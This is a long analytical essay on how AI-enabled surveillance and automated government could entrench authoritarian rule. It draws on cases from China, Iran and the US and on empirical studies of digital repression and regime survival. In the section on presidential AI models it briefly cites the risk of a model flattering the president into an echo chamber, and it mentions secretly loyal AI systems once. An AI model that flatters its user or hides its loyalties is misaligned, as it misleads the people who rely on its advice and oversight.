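Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines biometric, medical, location and communications data with records of electricity use and second-hand car sales. Some of the cameras that feed it run algorithms meant to recognise Uyghurs by their appearance. *From Democracies to Autocracies*, which draws mostly on sources examined in the summer of 2025, lists the platform among the systems still expanding. Elsewhere in China, the Sharp Eyes programme aimed at "100% coverage" of public space and connected more than 200 million cameras, according to a 2019 figure quoted by Barez, Friend and colleagues in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*.

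Surveillance systems can now use language models to answer critics as well as find them. Documents leaked in August 2025 described a system, built by the Chinese company GoLaxy, that monitors millions of posts a day and writes personalised replies designed to look authentic. Rozenshtein says the Chinese government has used the system against Hong Kong's protest movement and to influence elections in Taiwan.

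China has privacy laws, but they make exceptions for the state. Its constitution protects the secrecy of letters, except for state security and criminal investigations. Its 2021 data protection law covers government bodies as well as companies, but it lets officials collect data without consent when their duties require it, and citizens have no independent court where they can argue that the duties did not require it. East Germany's constitution also protected the post, and the last head of the mail department did not concede until November 1989 that no clear law permitted what his officers had been doing.

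### Surveillance in the United States

American agencies can avoid some legal limits by buying data. Phone apps record where their users go, and brokers collect and sell the records. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, generally requires the police to get a warrant before making a phone company hand over a customer's location history. The Court did not rule on purchases, so it is much less clear how far the amendment restricts them. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think it needed a warrant for data it bought. A bill that would have required one passed the House of Representatives in 2024 but not the Senate. As Ball describes, federal agencies still buy bulk datasets legally.

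Some states limit what their police may do with data from number-plate cameras, but much of that data belongs to businesses and homeowners' associations, and informal sharing has given federal agencies access that state law was meant to prevent. Officers must log a reason when they search Flock's database, but many write something so vague that an auditor could not tell a murder investigation from an officer looking up a former partner. Flock cannot detect such abuse itself.

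The government also watches its own staff. In January 2025 the Trump administration emailed federal employees an offer to resign, and the Department of Government Efficiency, its cost-cutting unit, used an AI model from Meta to sort the replies. It later asked employees to describe what they had done that week and used AI to assess whether their work was essential. Rozenshtein points out that the government could use the same technology to search every email and chat message for signs of disloyalty, and that most of this would be legal because employees have little right to privacy on government systems. He reports no case of this happening.

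The federal government is adopting AI quickly. Its inventory listed 3,611 uses in April 2026, of which 1,818 were in operation or being tested, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. The inventory covers every kind of use, so it gives little indication of how many involve surveillance.

Ball believes that all the technology for pervasive surveillance already exists, and that only policy and budgets prevent it. He is probably right about the separate parts. But his scenario, which he presents as hypothetical, also requires the FBI, immigration officers, data brokers and local police to join their systems and act on the results within hours. Xinjiang is much closer to having a working system, because one authority controls the cameras, the databases and the police.

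Other democracies have also had trouble limiting such systems. Barez and colleagues list cases in which oversight established by law did not work. British and French laws allowed bulk interception but kept oversight bodies from inspecting the raw data. Dutch members of parliament learned about a secret model for detecting welfare fraud only after leaks.

### People who could refuse

A ruler who knows who his opponents are still has to act against them, and his security forces may refuse to do it. In Bucharest in December 1989, soldiers stopped firing even though they knew whom Ceaușescu wanted gone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that a government also has to avoid treating its security forces, or the part of the population they come from, too badly, because those forces may overthrow it or stand aside while others do.

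Officials rarely refuse orders openly because doing so is dangerous, and delay is much safer. President Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the Oval Office and say "Do this! Do that!", and nothing would happen. Rozenshtein, who used to work at the Justice Department, says that civil servants can drag their feet, misread instructions or quietly resist, and that many don't know what the president wants. They can also leak information, as Snowden did.

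A government can make leaks less likely by automating only part of an organisation. Rozenshtein reports that with Project Maven, a US military system that analyses video, 20 people can do work that once took 2,000. Suppose each person who knew about an illegal operation had a one in a thousand chance of exposing it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them would expose it that year is 86% with 2,000 people and 2% with 20.

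Policing is the hardest of these jobs to automate fully. Rozenshtein imagines a president ordering an AI system to find everyone who has overstayed a visa and issue instructions for dealing with each of them, which immigration officers would carry out without question. The officers would no longer choose whom to pursue, but the president would still need them. If 10,000 officers each arrested one person a week, arresting a million people would take almost two years, and the officers could tire of the work in that time.

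Administration is easier to automate than the use of force, because officials mostly handle documents, which AI can draft, check and approve. The evidence on weapons is mixed. An AI-controlled F-16 has successfully fought human pilots in mock dogfights, and the Pentagon has detailed procedures for developing autonomous lethal weapons. But fighting an enemy aircraft is a clearer task than controlling a crowd, and a machine that shoots into a crowd may do a ruler as much harm as one that fails to. Armies and police forces that no longer need human obedience have been predicted but do not yet exist.

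### The president's artificial staff

Rozenshtein argues that AI would expand, in four ways, powers that the US president largely has already. A constant threat of AI-driven attacks could justify emergency powers that never lapse. Automated detection could let the government enforce every law against everyone. The government could also use AI to flood the public with official messages tailored to each reader. And military systems could act so quickly and secretly that Congress would learn of an operation only after it was over.

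Complete enforcement would change the practical effect of laws. Legislators set harsh penalties assuming that the authorities will catch few offenders and overlook trivial cases. If the authorities impose a $10,000 fine on one offender in a hundred, the expected penalty is $100. If AI catches every offender, the expected penalty rises to $10,000, though nobody has voted to raise it. Rozenshtein thinks the courts might not object, because treating every offender identically looks fair and AI may be more accurate than the police.

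The fifth change would give the president control over how officials use all these powers. The government could train a model on the president's speeches, orders and posts, and then use it to check every memo in every agency. Presidents have time for perhaps 20 or 30 issues. The model would predict their views on everything else, down to permits for building on wetlands, and they could keep it accurate by reviewing a sample of its decisions. Unlike the secretly loyal systems in *AI-Enabled Coups*, it would be publicly known to follow the president's wishes. Many lawyers, and increasingly the Supreme Court, believe that the constitution gives the president control of the whole executive branch, but in practice one person has not been able to supervise its nearly three million employees.

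Rozenshtein says that none of this needs AI beyond what exists now or will exist within a few years. The email sorting took place in 2025, but the model of the president's opinions does not exist, and a model that guessed those opinions from speeches may be badly wrong on a subject such as wetlands.

DiNapoli (2026), an army lawyer, thinks in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* that the greater danger is a model that carries information up to the president. It would draw on classified and unclassified data from across the government and advise the president directly, so the president would depend less on what department heads chose to report. Most current rules on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which do not bind the president. He thinks the Fourth Amendment would still forbid some monitoring of Americans and presidential records law would probably cover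 some of the model's output. He also warns that a model inclined to flatter its user could turn the Oval Office into an echo chamber.

Some people would welcome a president whose orders were carried out without delay. Voters choose the president but not the officials who stall, and the delays that hold back unlawful orders also hold back popular reforms. LawAI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* notes that reasonable people disagree about how far bureaucratic friction is an appropriate check on the executive. For authoritarian lock-in, though, the important case is a president who has decided not to leave office. Officials who can stall are useful in that case, even if they were an obstacle earlier in the president's term.

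### States that no longer need their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that AI could make governments less likely to serve their people, even if no one seeks power. Governments serve their people partly because they need them to pay taxes and join the army, and even a totalitarian state has to staff its secret police. The need for educated workers and willing soldiers encouraged governments to build schools and extend political rights. If AI does most of the work, the government can tax its output instead. Rulers would then have less reason to look after ordinary people and would lose less by taking away their rights.

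The evidence comes from rentier states, whose governments get most of their income from sources such as oil and tax their citizens little. These governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and they tend to be less answerable to the public. AI could put many more governments in that position and also give them a police force that does not need the public's help.

Elections could continue throughout. Politicians would ask AI what the law was and how to change it, and the systems that carried out the law might be too complicated for any oversight board to understand. Kulveit and colleagues think competition between countries would push even reluctant governments in this direction.

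Norway is a counterexample, since it grew rich on oil and stayed democratic. It had strong institutions before it found the oil, which suggests that a government can lose one reason to listen to its people and keep others. Politicians also court retired people, who do little paid work, because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that retired people are safe because the state still needs their children. Neither example settles the question, because nobody has seen a country in which the state needs almost no one.

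*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption matters because a half-automated state still needs its workers, who may notice what is happening while they can still strike.

### Who keeps the machines running

Another reply is that machines need people to make and maintain them. A drone needs batteries, spare parts and someone to replace a broken rotor. Data centres need chips, which come from a small number of very complicated factories. Both run on software that somebody has to keep secure. A ruler who dismissed the riot police would come to depend on technicians and suppliers.

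Iran bought 79 F-14 fighters from the United States in the 1970s, but after the 1979 revolution the United States stopped selling it parts. Iranian crews had to strip some of the planes for parts, but they kept others flying for decades, so losing the supplier weakened the air force without disarming it.

Opponents can use a poorly secured surveillance system against its owner. In 2021 hackers who opposed the Belarusian ruler Alexander Lukashenko broke into the interior ministry's computers and took passport records, police files and recordings of tapped calls. The theft embarrassed the regime but did not bring it down. A break-in at a ministry whose computers also controlled armed machines could do much more damage.

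Power may also pass to whoever prepares the ruler's decisions. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) describes how the Hongwu Emperor of China abolished the post of prime minister in 1380 to keep all executive power for the throne. There was too much paperwork for one man, so others drafted the replies. The emperor could approve a draft or write a new one, and approving was so much easier that the drafters gradually gained the real power. A ruler who governs through AI would have the same problem, because checking a long legal document properly takes about as much work as writing it. The people who train and configure the system could then shape policy without anyone noticing.

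So automation would probably not free a ruler from depending on others, but it could greatly reduce their number, and a few thousand well-paid technicians are easier to watch than 91,000 secret policemen. Unlike a soldier facing a crowd, who may see a neighbour in it, an engineer updating a server has no contact with the people being controlled. A soldier's refusal also matters at once, whereas a mechanics' strike might take several weeks to ground the drones.

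The people on whom a ruler newly depends don't have any particular reason to protect the public. Oil states have long relied on foreign engineers and customers, who were mostly interested in the oil. A foreign chip supplier might stop deliveries over an unpaid bill or a border dispute but ignore the abolition of elections. A ruler's dependence on such people is therefore much stronger evidence that an automated regime could fall than that it would have to listen to its citizens.

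AI might eventually maintain surveillance and enforcement systems without human help. It already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, but repairing drones and running chip factories would take large numbers of capable robots. Until those exist, a regime that meant to last for centuries would repeatedly need people outside its leadership to agree to supply new chips and batteries.

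## What the evidence shows about surveillance and regime survival

Surveillance might reduce protests against a regime, prolong its rule, or make its rule impossible to end. Only the last would be authoritarian lock-in. Researchers have fairly good evidence that digital repression reduces protests, weak evidence that it prolongs dictatorships, and no direct evidence about whether it can cause lock-in. It is hard to see how they could get direct evidence soon.

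### Fewer protests

Protest has become a bigger danger to dictatorships. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) extends the dataset of Geddes and colleagues to 2017. Of the regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000, coups ended about a third and protests ended 16%. Of those that fell from 2001 to 2017, coups ended about 9% and protests ended 23%.

The study's index of digital repression combines six yearly expert ratings of how far each government censored, monitored and shut down social media, filtered and shut down the internet, and replaced foreign platforms with ones it controlled. The study followed each dictatorship over time. A one-unit rise in the index, slightly more than one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores spread), lowered the chance of any anti-government protest in the following year by 4 to 6 percentage points. The usual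 chance was 58%, so a regime that made this change would still face protests in most years.

Cambodia is one possible example of this pattern. Large protests followed a fraudulent election in 2013. The government temporarily blocked Facebook, closed internet cafés in one province, set up a "Cyber War Team" to look for online opposition, and gave itself more control over telecoms companies. The number of protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the government also used a good deal of ordinary force, so it is hard to know how much the digital measures contributed to the decline.

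AI plays only a small part in this index, since a government can shut down the internet without it. The best evidence on AI itself comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government purchasing contracts. They identified contracts between makers of facial-recognition AI and police or other security agencies. When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation, the local agencies' purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

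If the police buy AI where there is unrest, places with more AI will tend to have more unrest even if the AI reduces it, which makes it harder to tell whether the technology works. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get round this problem. When unrest is breaking out somewhere in China, local weather such as thunder affects whether it also breaks out in a particular prefecture, an administrative area made up of several counties. They could therefore test whether weather that usually encourages unrest had less effect where the police already owned more AI.

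This kind of weather raised unrest less where police had more AI. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, a one-standard-deviation increase in such weather raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation above average, the increase was about 0.69, or a quarter less. A one-standard-deviation increase in the combined stock of AI and high-resolution cameras cut the effect by more than half, while cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by bodies such as schools and hospitals made no clear difference either, which suggests that the result does not just reflect better-run local governments.

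The estimates are imprecise, however. In two of the four versions of the main test, the effect of AI alone is statistically significant only at the weaker 10% level. Police purchases, unlike the weather, are not random, so something else that changed along with them could explain part of the result. In average weather, prefectures that had built up both AI and cameras had more unrest, presumably because they had bought the equipment in response to unrest that was still going on. Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests. Beraja and colleagues say they do not believe that China owes its stability mainly to AI, at least so far.

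The political scientist Minxin Pei, interviewed by Cheung (2024), argues that authoritarian rule in China depends less on facial recognition and GPS tracking than on the people who staff a Leninist surveillance state. That may be changing, since Beraja and colleagues found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks.

### Arrests, welfare and violence

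Protests can become rarer because people are content, because they are afraid, or because the organisers are in prison. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that surveillance encourages dictators to rely more on prison and less on keeping people content. A ruler who cannot tell committed opponents from people with mild complaints has to keep most of the population reasonably satisfied, for example with pensions and hospitals, so that those with mild complaints don't join protests. Surveillance lets the ruler identify and arrest the committed opponents, and spend less on everyone else.

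Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police system that joined population databases, identity checks and internet monitoring. If a known petitioner bought a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. Some of China's roughly 3,000 counties got a finished system earlier than others, so Xu could compare changes in those counties with changes in counties that didn't have one yet. Spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose 3.6% to 11.6% more in the early counties, depending on the statistical method.

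A second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties. These counties then had an average of about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than other counties. The average across all counties was 0.13. The pilots together had roughly sixty extra prisoners a year, counting only cases that human rights groups had recorded. This increase is small for so large a country, and it fits Xu's account of a government that uses surveillance to pick out individuals.

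Welfare and agricultural spending grew more slowly in counties with the first-phase surveillance system. The total shortfall was about 60% larger than the increase in security spending, so that increase cannot fully explain it. Holding back welfare and agricultural spending may save a regime money, but it also makes the regime more dependent on surveillance. If the system later fails to find opposition organisers, the people they try to recruit will have less reason to stay loyal.

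By 2017 the pilot counties no longer had more political prisoners than the others. Xu suggests that local governments may already have arrested most dissidents, or that dissidents may have learned to hide, but has no data to distinguish the two. The difference matters for lock-in, because surveillance had largely succeeded if most dissidents had been arrested, and had largely stopped working if they were hiding. A third possibility is that the other counties had installed similar cameras by then. Xu did not measure protests or regime survival.

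Frantz and colleagues found that when a dictatorship increased its digital repression, torture and political killings tended to increase too. They cite Egypt, where the government put spyware on dissidents' phones, read their messages, traced their contacts, and then arrested at least 33 opposition figures. Knowing whom to arrest may make a government more willing to use force, because it runs less risk of enraging bystanders.

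### Damage to trust

Surveillance can harm a society for decades even if it fails to save the regime. *The long-term costs of government surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) compares parts of East Germany that had different numbers of Stasi informers. It looks at places on either side of administrative borders to separate the effect of spying from other local differences. After reunification, people in the more heavily spied-on places trusted each other and public institutions less. They also had lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment.

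*The long shadow of Stasi spying*, published by IZA, a German institute for labour economics, estimates that turnout at later elections would have been 1.8 percentage points higher without any spying. Counties with more spies also produced fewer patents per person. These estimates assume that places on either side of a border would otherwise have developed similarly.

Such mistrust could help a dictator in the short run, since people who suspect their neighbours find it hard to organise. But a dictatorship that makes its people poorer and less inventive may fall further behind its rivals, as Caplan thought isolated totalitarian states would.

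Digital surveillance may avoid some of this cost. *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu, 2020) reports a survey experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities. Both kinds of surveillance discouraged political participation, but digital surveillance was less likely to reduce the regime's legitimacy or people's trust in one another. Xu attributes this difference to the absence of a human agent intruding on private life. A camera does not make people suspect their friends of being informers. However, students' survey answers are much weaker evidence than decades of life after the Stasi, and nobody can yet observe the long-term effects of AI surveillance.

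### Longer rule

Frantz and colleagues also tested whether digital repression keeps regimes in power, which neither Xu nor Beraja and colleagues tried to do. Their data for 2001 to 2017 include 41 regime collapses, not counting those caused by foreign invasion, and the yearly risk of collapse was about 3.7%. When they compared regimes, those scoring one unit higher on digital repression had a yearly risk about 1.3 percentage points lower.

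If those risks stayed constant, the median regime would last about 29 years instead of 18. Eleven more years of dictatorship would be terrible for the people living under it. But the lower risk, 2.4% a year, is still more than thirty times the 0.07% a year that would give a regime an even chance of lasting a thousand years.

Even this modest result is fragile. It was no longer statistically significant under two other standard methods, and it depends on comparing very different countries. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, for example, both score near the top for digital repression, but they also have oil money to buy support. The analysis adjusted for national income, which may not fully capture that difference.

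In the analysis that instead followed each regime over time, as the protest analysis had, an increase in digital repression made almost no difference to the risk of collapse. With only 41 collapses, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect, so it doesn't show that digital repression is useless to a regime. A regime may also suppress many small protests that would never have threatened it, and still fall to a large one or to its own officers.

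Frantz and colleagues mention that the typical dictatorship since 2000 has governed for almost 25 years, compared with about a decade between 1946 and 2000. Digital tools may have contributed to this increase, but many fragile regimes had already fallen by 2000, so the ones that remained were probably sturdier to begin with.

Their data end several years before language models could read a population's messages. *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* (Feldstein, 2026) measures how much digital repression governments use, with data up to 2024, so researchers could now repeat the survival test with a longer series. The index does not measure how long governments last. *From Democracies to Autocracies*, published in June 2026, compares AI systems but does not try to measure whether they kept anyone in power.

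The effect could grow, because repression seems to improve the technology it uses. Beraja and colleagues looked at companies that won their first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest. Within two years these companies had produced about ten more software products than expected, an increase of 49%. Some of the extra products were for commercial customers, and the companies became about three times as likely to start exporting. Companies without such contracts did not appear to lose business as a result. So unrest leads the police to buy AI, police money and data help the supplier improve it, and the police can then buy something better.

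This cycle has limits. Beraja and colleagues counted new products and major upgrades, most of which were small advances. Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, agree that surveillance gives Chinese companies valuable data for training AI. But they argue that censorship restricts the flow of information and makes it harder for scientists to choose their own research, so a government that gains data might still end up with fewer new ideas.

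### Rule that cannot end

No study has measured whether surveillance can make a regime permanent, and ordinary statistics could not show it for a very long time. If fifty dictatorships used the best available surveillance for twenty years and none fell, that would be 1,000 regime-years without a collapse. But even if each regime had a 0.3% yearly risk of collapse, about four times the thousand-year benchmark, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance that none would fall in that time.

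Researchers would need about 4,300 regime-years without a collapse to rule out an annual risk of collapse above 0.07% with the same confidence. The world's autocracies accumulated only slightly more than that between 1946 and 2010, and 226 of them fell. To judge the danger of lock-in before it happens, researchers therefore have to study how surveillance works and whether better technology could remove its weaknesses.

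### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that better technology cannot eliminate errors in predicting who is dangerous. The evidence is uncertain, so somebody must choose how suspicious a person has to look before the police act. A low threshold catches more opponents but also produces more false positives. The innocent people flagged become angry and learn that obedience has not kept them safe, and investigating them wastes police time. A high threshold harms fewer innocent people but misses more real opponents, and the ruler may feel secure while they organise. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

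Automation makes the dilemma harder to manage. A system that acts without human approval can turn a small error rate into thousands of wrongful punishments across a country. If officials review every case, alerts pile up and the government loses the speed it bought the system for. The system is also trained on past behaviour, and people change how they behave once they work out what the police are looking for.

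In practice a government may keep moving the threshold. Beijing judges local officials partly on whether they prevent unrest, so these officials tend to be too strict. When this makes people angry enough, Beijing relaxes the rules, then tightens them again before the next sensitive date. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this cycle "threshold whiplash".

Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at some police work, such as recognising a known suspect in a controlled place. Searching millions of people for unknown opponents is much harder. This distinction helps explain why Frantz and colleagues expected digital surveillance to avoid the collateral damage of older methods, while Anastasopoulos and Lian expect it to cause more. The Egyptian government, for example, already knew whose phones it wanted to read. It would have had far more trouble identifying future dissidents among people who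 had never said anything political.

### China's health codes and Iran's uprising

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China's Covid health code, an app that gave each person a green, yellow or red status. The status could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter a public place or leave home. Some people got a red code and had to quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In 2022 customers of several rural banks in Henan province could not withdraw their money and planned to travel there to protest. Local officials reportedly turned their codes red to stop them.

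In October 2022 someone hung banners on Beijing's Sitong Bridge attacking the surveillance state and the "dictator". In November protests against lockdowns spread to many cities, and people held up blank sheets of paper so that there were no forbidden words to punish. On 7 December the government announced its biggest relaxation of Covid rules since the pandemic began. It also detained or pressured some protesters and suppressed discussion of the protests.

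The case supports part of the argument. Nearly three years of rigid and sometimes arbitrary control did produce anger, and the system could not stop crowds from gathering, even though it could stop individuals from travelling. But officials in Henan used the codes deliberately to stop people they had already identified, so those codes were not prediction errors. The crowds were also protesting against lockdowns in general, which would have been unpopular even with perfectly accurate codes. After the government gave way on Covid, it could still track down protesters, and the Communist Party remained in power.

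After the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests that began in 2022, Iran's government installed AI cameras to find women who broke its rules on covering their hair and bodies, but many women kept breaking them. In January 2026, millions of people in all 31 provinces joined what Anastasopoulos and Lian describe as the largest protests since 1979. The regime survived by using live ammunition and bringing in foreign Shia militias. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the death toll may have exceeded thirty thousand, but give no source for this figure.

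Iran is good evidence that a government with AI cameras can still face an enormous uprising, although its cameras were meant to detect uncovered hair, not organisers. It is much weaker evidence that such governments are fragile, because Iran's government survived. It survived because enough armed people obeyed orders to shoot, which Ceaușescu's soldiers had stopped doing in 1989.

### Whether better AI would help

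To show that false positives are unavoidable, Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If the system correctly classifies 99% of the threats and 99% of the innocent, it will probably catch nine or all ten of the threats, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, 1% of the other 999,990. Only about one in a thousand of the people it flags is a threat. They write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic.

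The arithmetic is correct for a single test, but a government can retest the people it flags instead of arresting them all. If a second check is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, it clears 99% of the innocent people still flagged. A third such check clears 99% of those who remain.

| Checks that a person has failed | Innocent people left, if mistakes are independent | Innocent people left, if a tenth of the first mistakes recur every time | Threats left |
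|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9.9 |
| Two | 100 | 1,090 | 9.8 |
| Three | 1 | 1,001 | 9.7 |

With independent checks, the police end up with about one innocent person and nine or ten real threats. In a country of 1.4 billion people with the same share of threats, that would be about 1,400 innocent people and more than 13,000 threats. A ruler would probably find that acceptable. Better AI could make each check more accurate and the extra checks cheap.

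Independent checks are hard to arrange, though. Suppose a phone contract is in the wrong person's name. Three models that separately analyze messages, movements and friendships may all use that contract to identify the phone's owner, and all three will flag the same innocent person. A detective who reads the first model's report before investigating may also accept its conclusion. As the table shows, if a tenth of the first mistakes recur in every check, about a thousand innocent people will remain flagged however many checks the police add.

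It may also be impossible to make even one check 99% accurate. A population with ten real threats provides very few examples for training a model, and too few to measure its accuracy properly. Some people who will join an uprising next year have no intention of doing so today. They will decide after a relative is arrested or a crowd passes their window, so their messages can't reveal the decision beforehand.

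People also adapt to surveillance. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. If the police look for certain words, people use other words, or leave their phones at home and talk in person. But a group that speaks only in code to a few trusted friends will find it hard to recruit strangers, and leaving a phone at home may itself look suspicious. Surveillance might therefore stop opponents from building a movement even if it never identifies them.

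Their last reason for doubt is that officials and suppliers distort the information. Local governments hide unrest when leaders want calm and exaggerate threats when leaders want vigilance, while companies overstate how well their products work. More accurate models would not make officials or companies more honest, but they might let a central government rely less on its local officials if it could examine the original messages and camera footage directly.

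### When a regime can afford mistakes

How many false positives a regime will accept depends on how much each one harms it. After a single check, the police would have to punish about 1,000 innocent people for every real threat. This is worthwhile for a ruler only if missing a threat harms the regime more than 1,000 times as much as punishing an innocent person. Imprisoning someone requires a cell and guards, and it makes enemies of the prisoner's family. Cancelling someone's train ticket for one weekend takes almost no resources, and the passenger may blame a computer fault. AI makes such mild punishments easy to impose on many people, so a regime could require little suspicion for them and much more for prison.

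A regime can also frighten people into obedience even when most of those it punishes are innocent. In the example above, a person who stays loyal has a 1% chance of being flagged, while a person who becomes a real threat has a 99% chance, so obedience is still much safer. Deterrence requires only that difference, even though Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that people learn from false positives that obedience does not guarantee safety.

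Mistaken repression builds hostility to a government over time, and so does well-aimed repression. Karpa and colleagues describe research on Saudi Arabia, where the government imprisoned well-known online activists. The activists criticised the government less after their release, but their followers became more hostile to it, and more people searched for the activists' names on Google. Xu notes that governments have a reason to keep most of their preventive repression hidden and publicise only a few cases as a warning.

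### What fear hides from rulers

When people fear their government, it is hard to tell what they think of it. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for pretending in public to support something one privately opposes. Citizens may march in parades and praise the leader online while hoping for the leader's fall. This deceives both the ruler and other citizens, who may each think they are almost alone in their opposition.

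A revolt can surprise everyone. Suppose a hundred people all want the ruler gone. One will protest alone, another will join if one person is already protesting, another if two are, and so on, until all hundred are in the street. But if the second person would join only after two others had, the first would protest alone and nobody would follow. Discontent is almost the same in both cases, so a ruler who only counts protesters learns very little about the danger.

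Xu sees surveillance as a solution to the ruler's ignorance, because it reveals what individuals really think. Anastasopoulos and Lian think it makes that ignorance worse, because frightened people hide their views and AI learns from their pretence. Both can be right, depending on whether people know that someone is watching. Xu accepts that repression may lead citizens to hide their opinions even more carefully in the long run.

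A regime may want people to know about its surveillance. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that governments benefit when people overestimate AI, because people who believe the system sees everything censor themselves, which spares the state the work. They call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know when the guard is looking. The bluff can collapse when people see the system fail, as they did in Henan and Tehran. But as the technology improves, people's belief in it becomes more accurate. A ruler whose people censor themselves also gets less honest information from them.

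Private conversations with AI systems might give a ruler both. People may ask a chatbot things that they would not ask a colleague, such as how to emigrate, whether a news report is true, or how to complain about a corrupt official. Because they want help and have no audience to impress, their questions could be a better guide to their opinions than anything they post. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, China's rules for generative AI services already include identity verification, so a conversation could be linked to a person.

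This is speculation, and chatbot monitoring would have the same problem as other surveillance. Once the police arrest a few people for what they told a chatbot, others will be more careful or will run an open-weight model on their own computers. A ruler who wanted to keep learning from these conversations would have to avoid using them for arrests, or at least hide the connection. Even if people were completely honest, a chatbot's records might show that all hundred people in the example wanted the ruler gone, but not how many others each of them would wait for before joining in, because they may not know that themselves.

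A ruler might do better to use the information from surveillance to fix the problems people complain about. Frantz and colleagues describe how the Chinese authorities often leave online complaints about local corruption uncensored to monitor local officials. A government that learned from millions of private conversations that people were furious about hospital fees could cut the fees before anyone protested. It would become more secure without arresting anybody or becoming more accountable. But the officials responsible for the hospitals would have an incentive to soften the summary of these complaints before it reached the ruler.

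## How each route can lead to the other

Each route can lead to the other, though it doesn't always. A government that forbids people to build a technology has to monitor them to find out whether they are building it anyway. If a government already uses AI to watch people, it will care who supplies that AI and who else has it, which gives it a reason to control who can build it.

### What it takes to enforce a ban

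The amount of surveillance a licensing rule requires depends mostly on how easily people could break it unnoticed. The Civil Aeronautics Board kept new airlines off interstate routes for decades without spying on anyone, because an airline can't operate in secret. Romania's typewriter decree needed much more police work, because a typewriter is easy to hide.

Inspectors could enforce a licence for training frontier models by visiting a fairly small number of large data centres, perhaps with help from monitoring built into the chips. But to enforce a ban on an open-weight model that had already been released, a government would have to search private computers for copies, or at least watch what people download.

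Enforcement can also spread as training gets cheaper. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a 44-fold fall in cost over seven years, or a factor of about 1.7 a year. At that rate, a dangerous ability that cost $1 billion to train today would cost $1 million in about thirteen years. Officials who began by inspecting a handful of companies would then have to watch every university and medium-sized firm, or give up the ban. The rate comes from image classifiers and may be wrong for frontier models, but a different rate would only change how long this takes. A licence required only for the most advanced models at any given time avoids the problem, as long as the older models are safe for everyone to have.

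### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if invention were not safe, and compares it to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and Bostrom attributes this to luck.

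His main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but he supposes that a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough. Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would have had the same idea, and he could hardly have persuaded them to keep it secret without telling them what it was. If the US government had banned nuclear physics, some of the students it expelled would have guessed why. After the first few cities were destroyed, the government would have tried to confiscate glass and batteries, using paid informers, police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring. In this story, a rule about who may do physics leads to a police state within a few steps, even though nobody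 involved wants a dictatorship.

The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone strongly opposes. There is also no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives vary widely, and a few people would be willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a loss of more than half of global output for over a decade.

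The Next Web (2019) lists the four responses Bostrom considers: restricting technological development, changing the range of people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He thinks a general ability to cope with such inventions would require both the policing and the governance.

Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He concludes only that there is a "pro tanto" reason to strengthen surveillance and preventive policing, meaning a reason that other considerations could outweigh, and he leaves many of those considerations out of the paper. This is not a call for worldwide surveillance, though many readers have taken it as one. But he does argue that if an invention let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people with easily available materials, only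 real-time surveillance of the whole world would give civilisation a general capacity to deal with it. In some scenarios, the system would have to exist before the invention did. This timing is the most worrying part for authoritarian lock-in, because a government would have to build the system to meet a danger that nobody had yet seen.

Bostrom also suggests more limited measures for biology. Laboratories could check the backgrounds of their staff, and a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed to own a synthesis machine. That would require far less spying on the public, since the state would mainly have to watch the companies. It would also put an important technology into very few hands, which is what Howard feared from AI licensing. Here the two routes are alternatives, because a government can either restrict who has a dangerous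 tool or let many people have it and watch them all.

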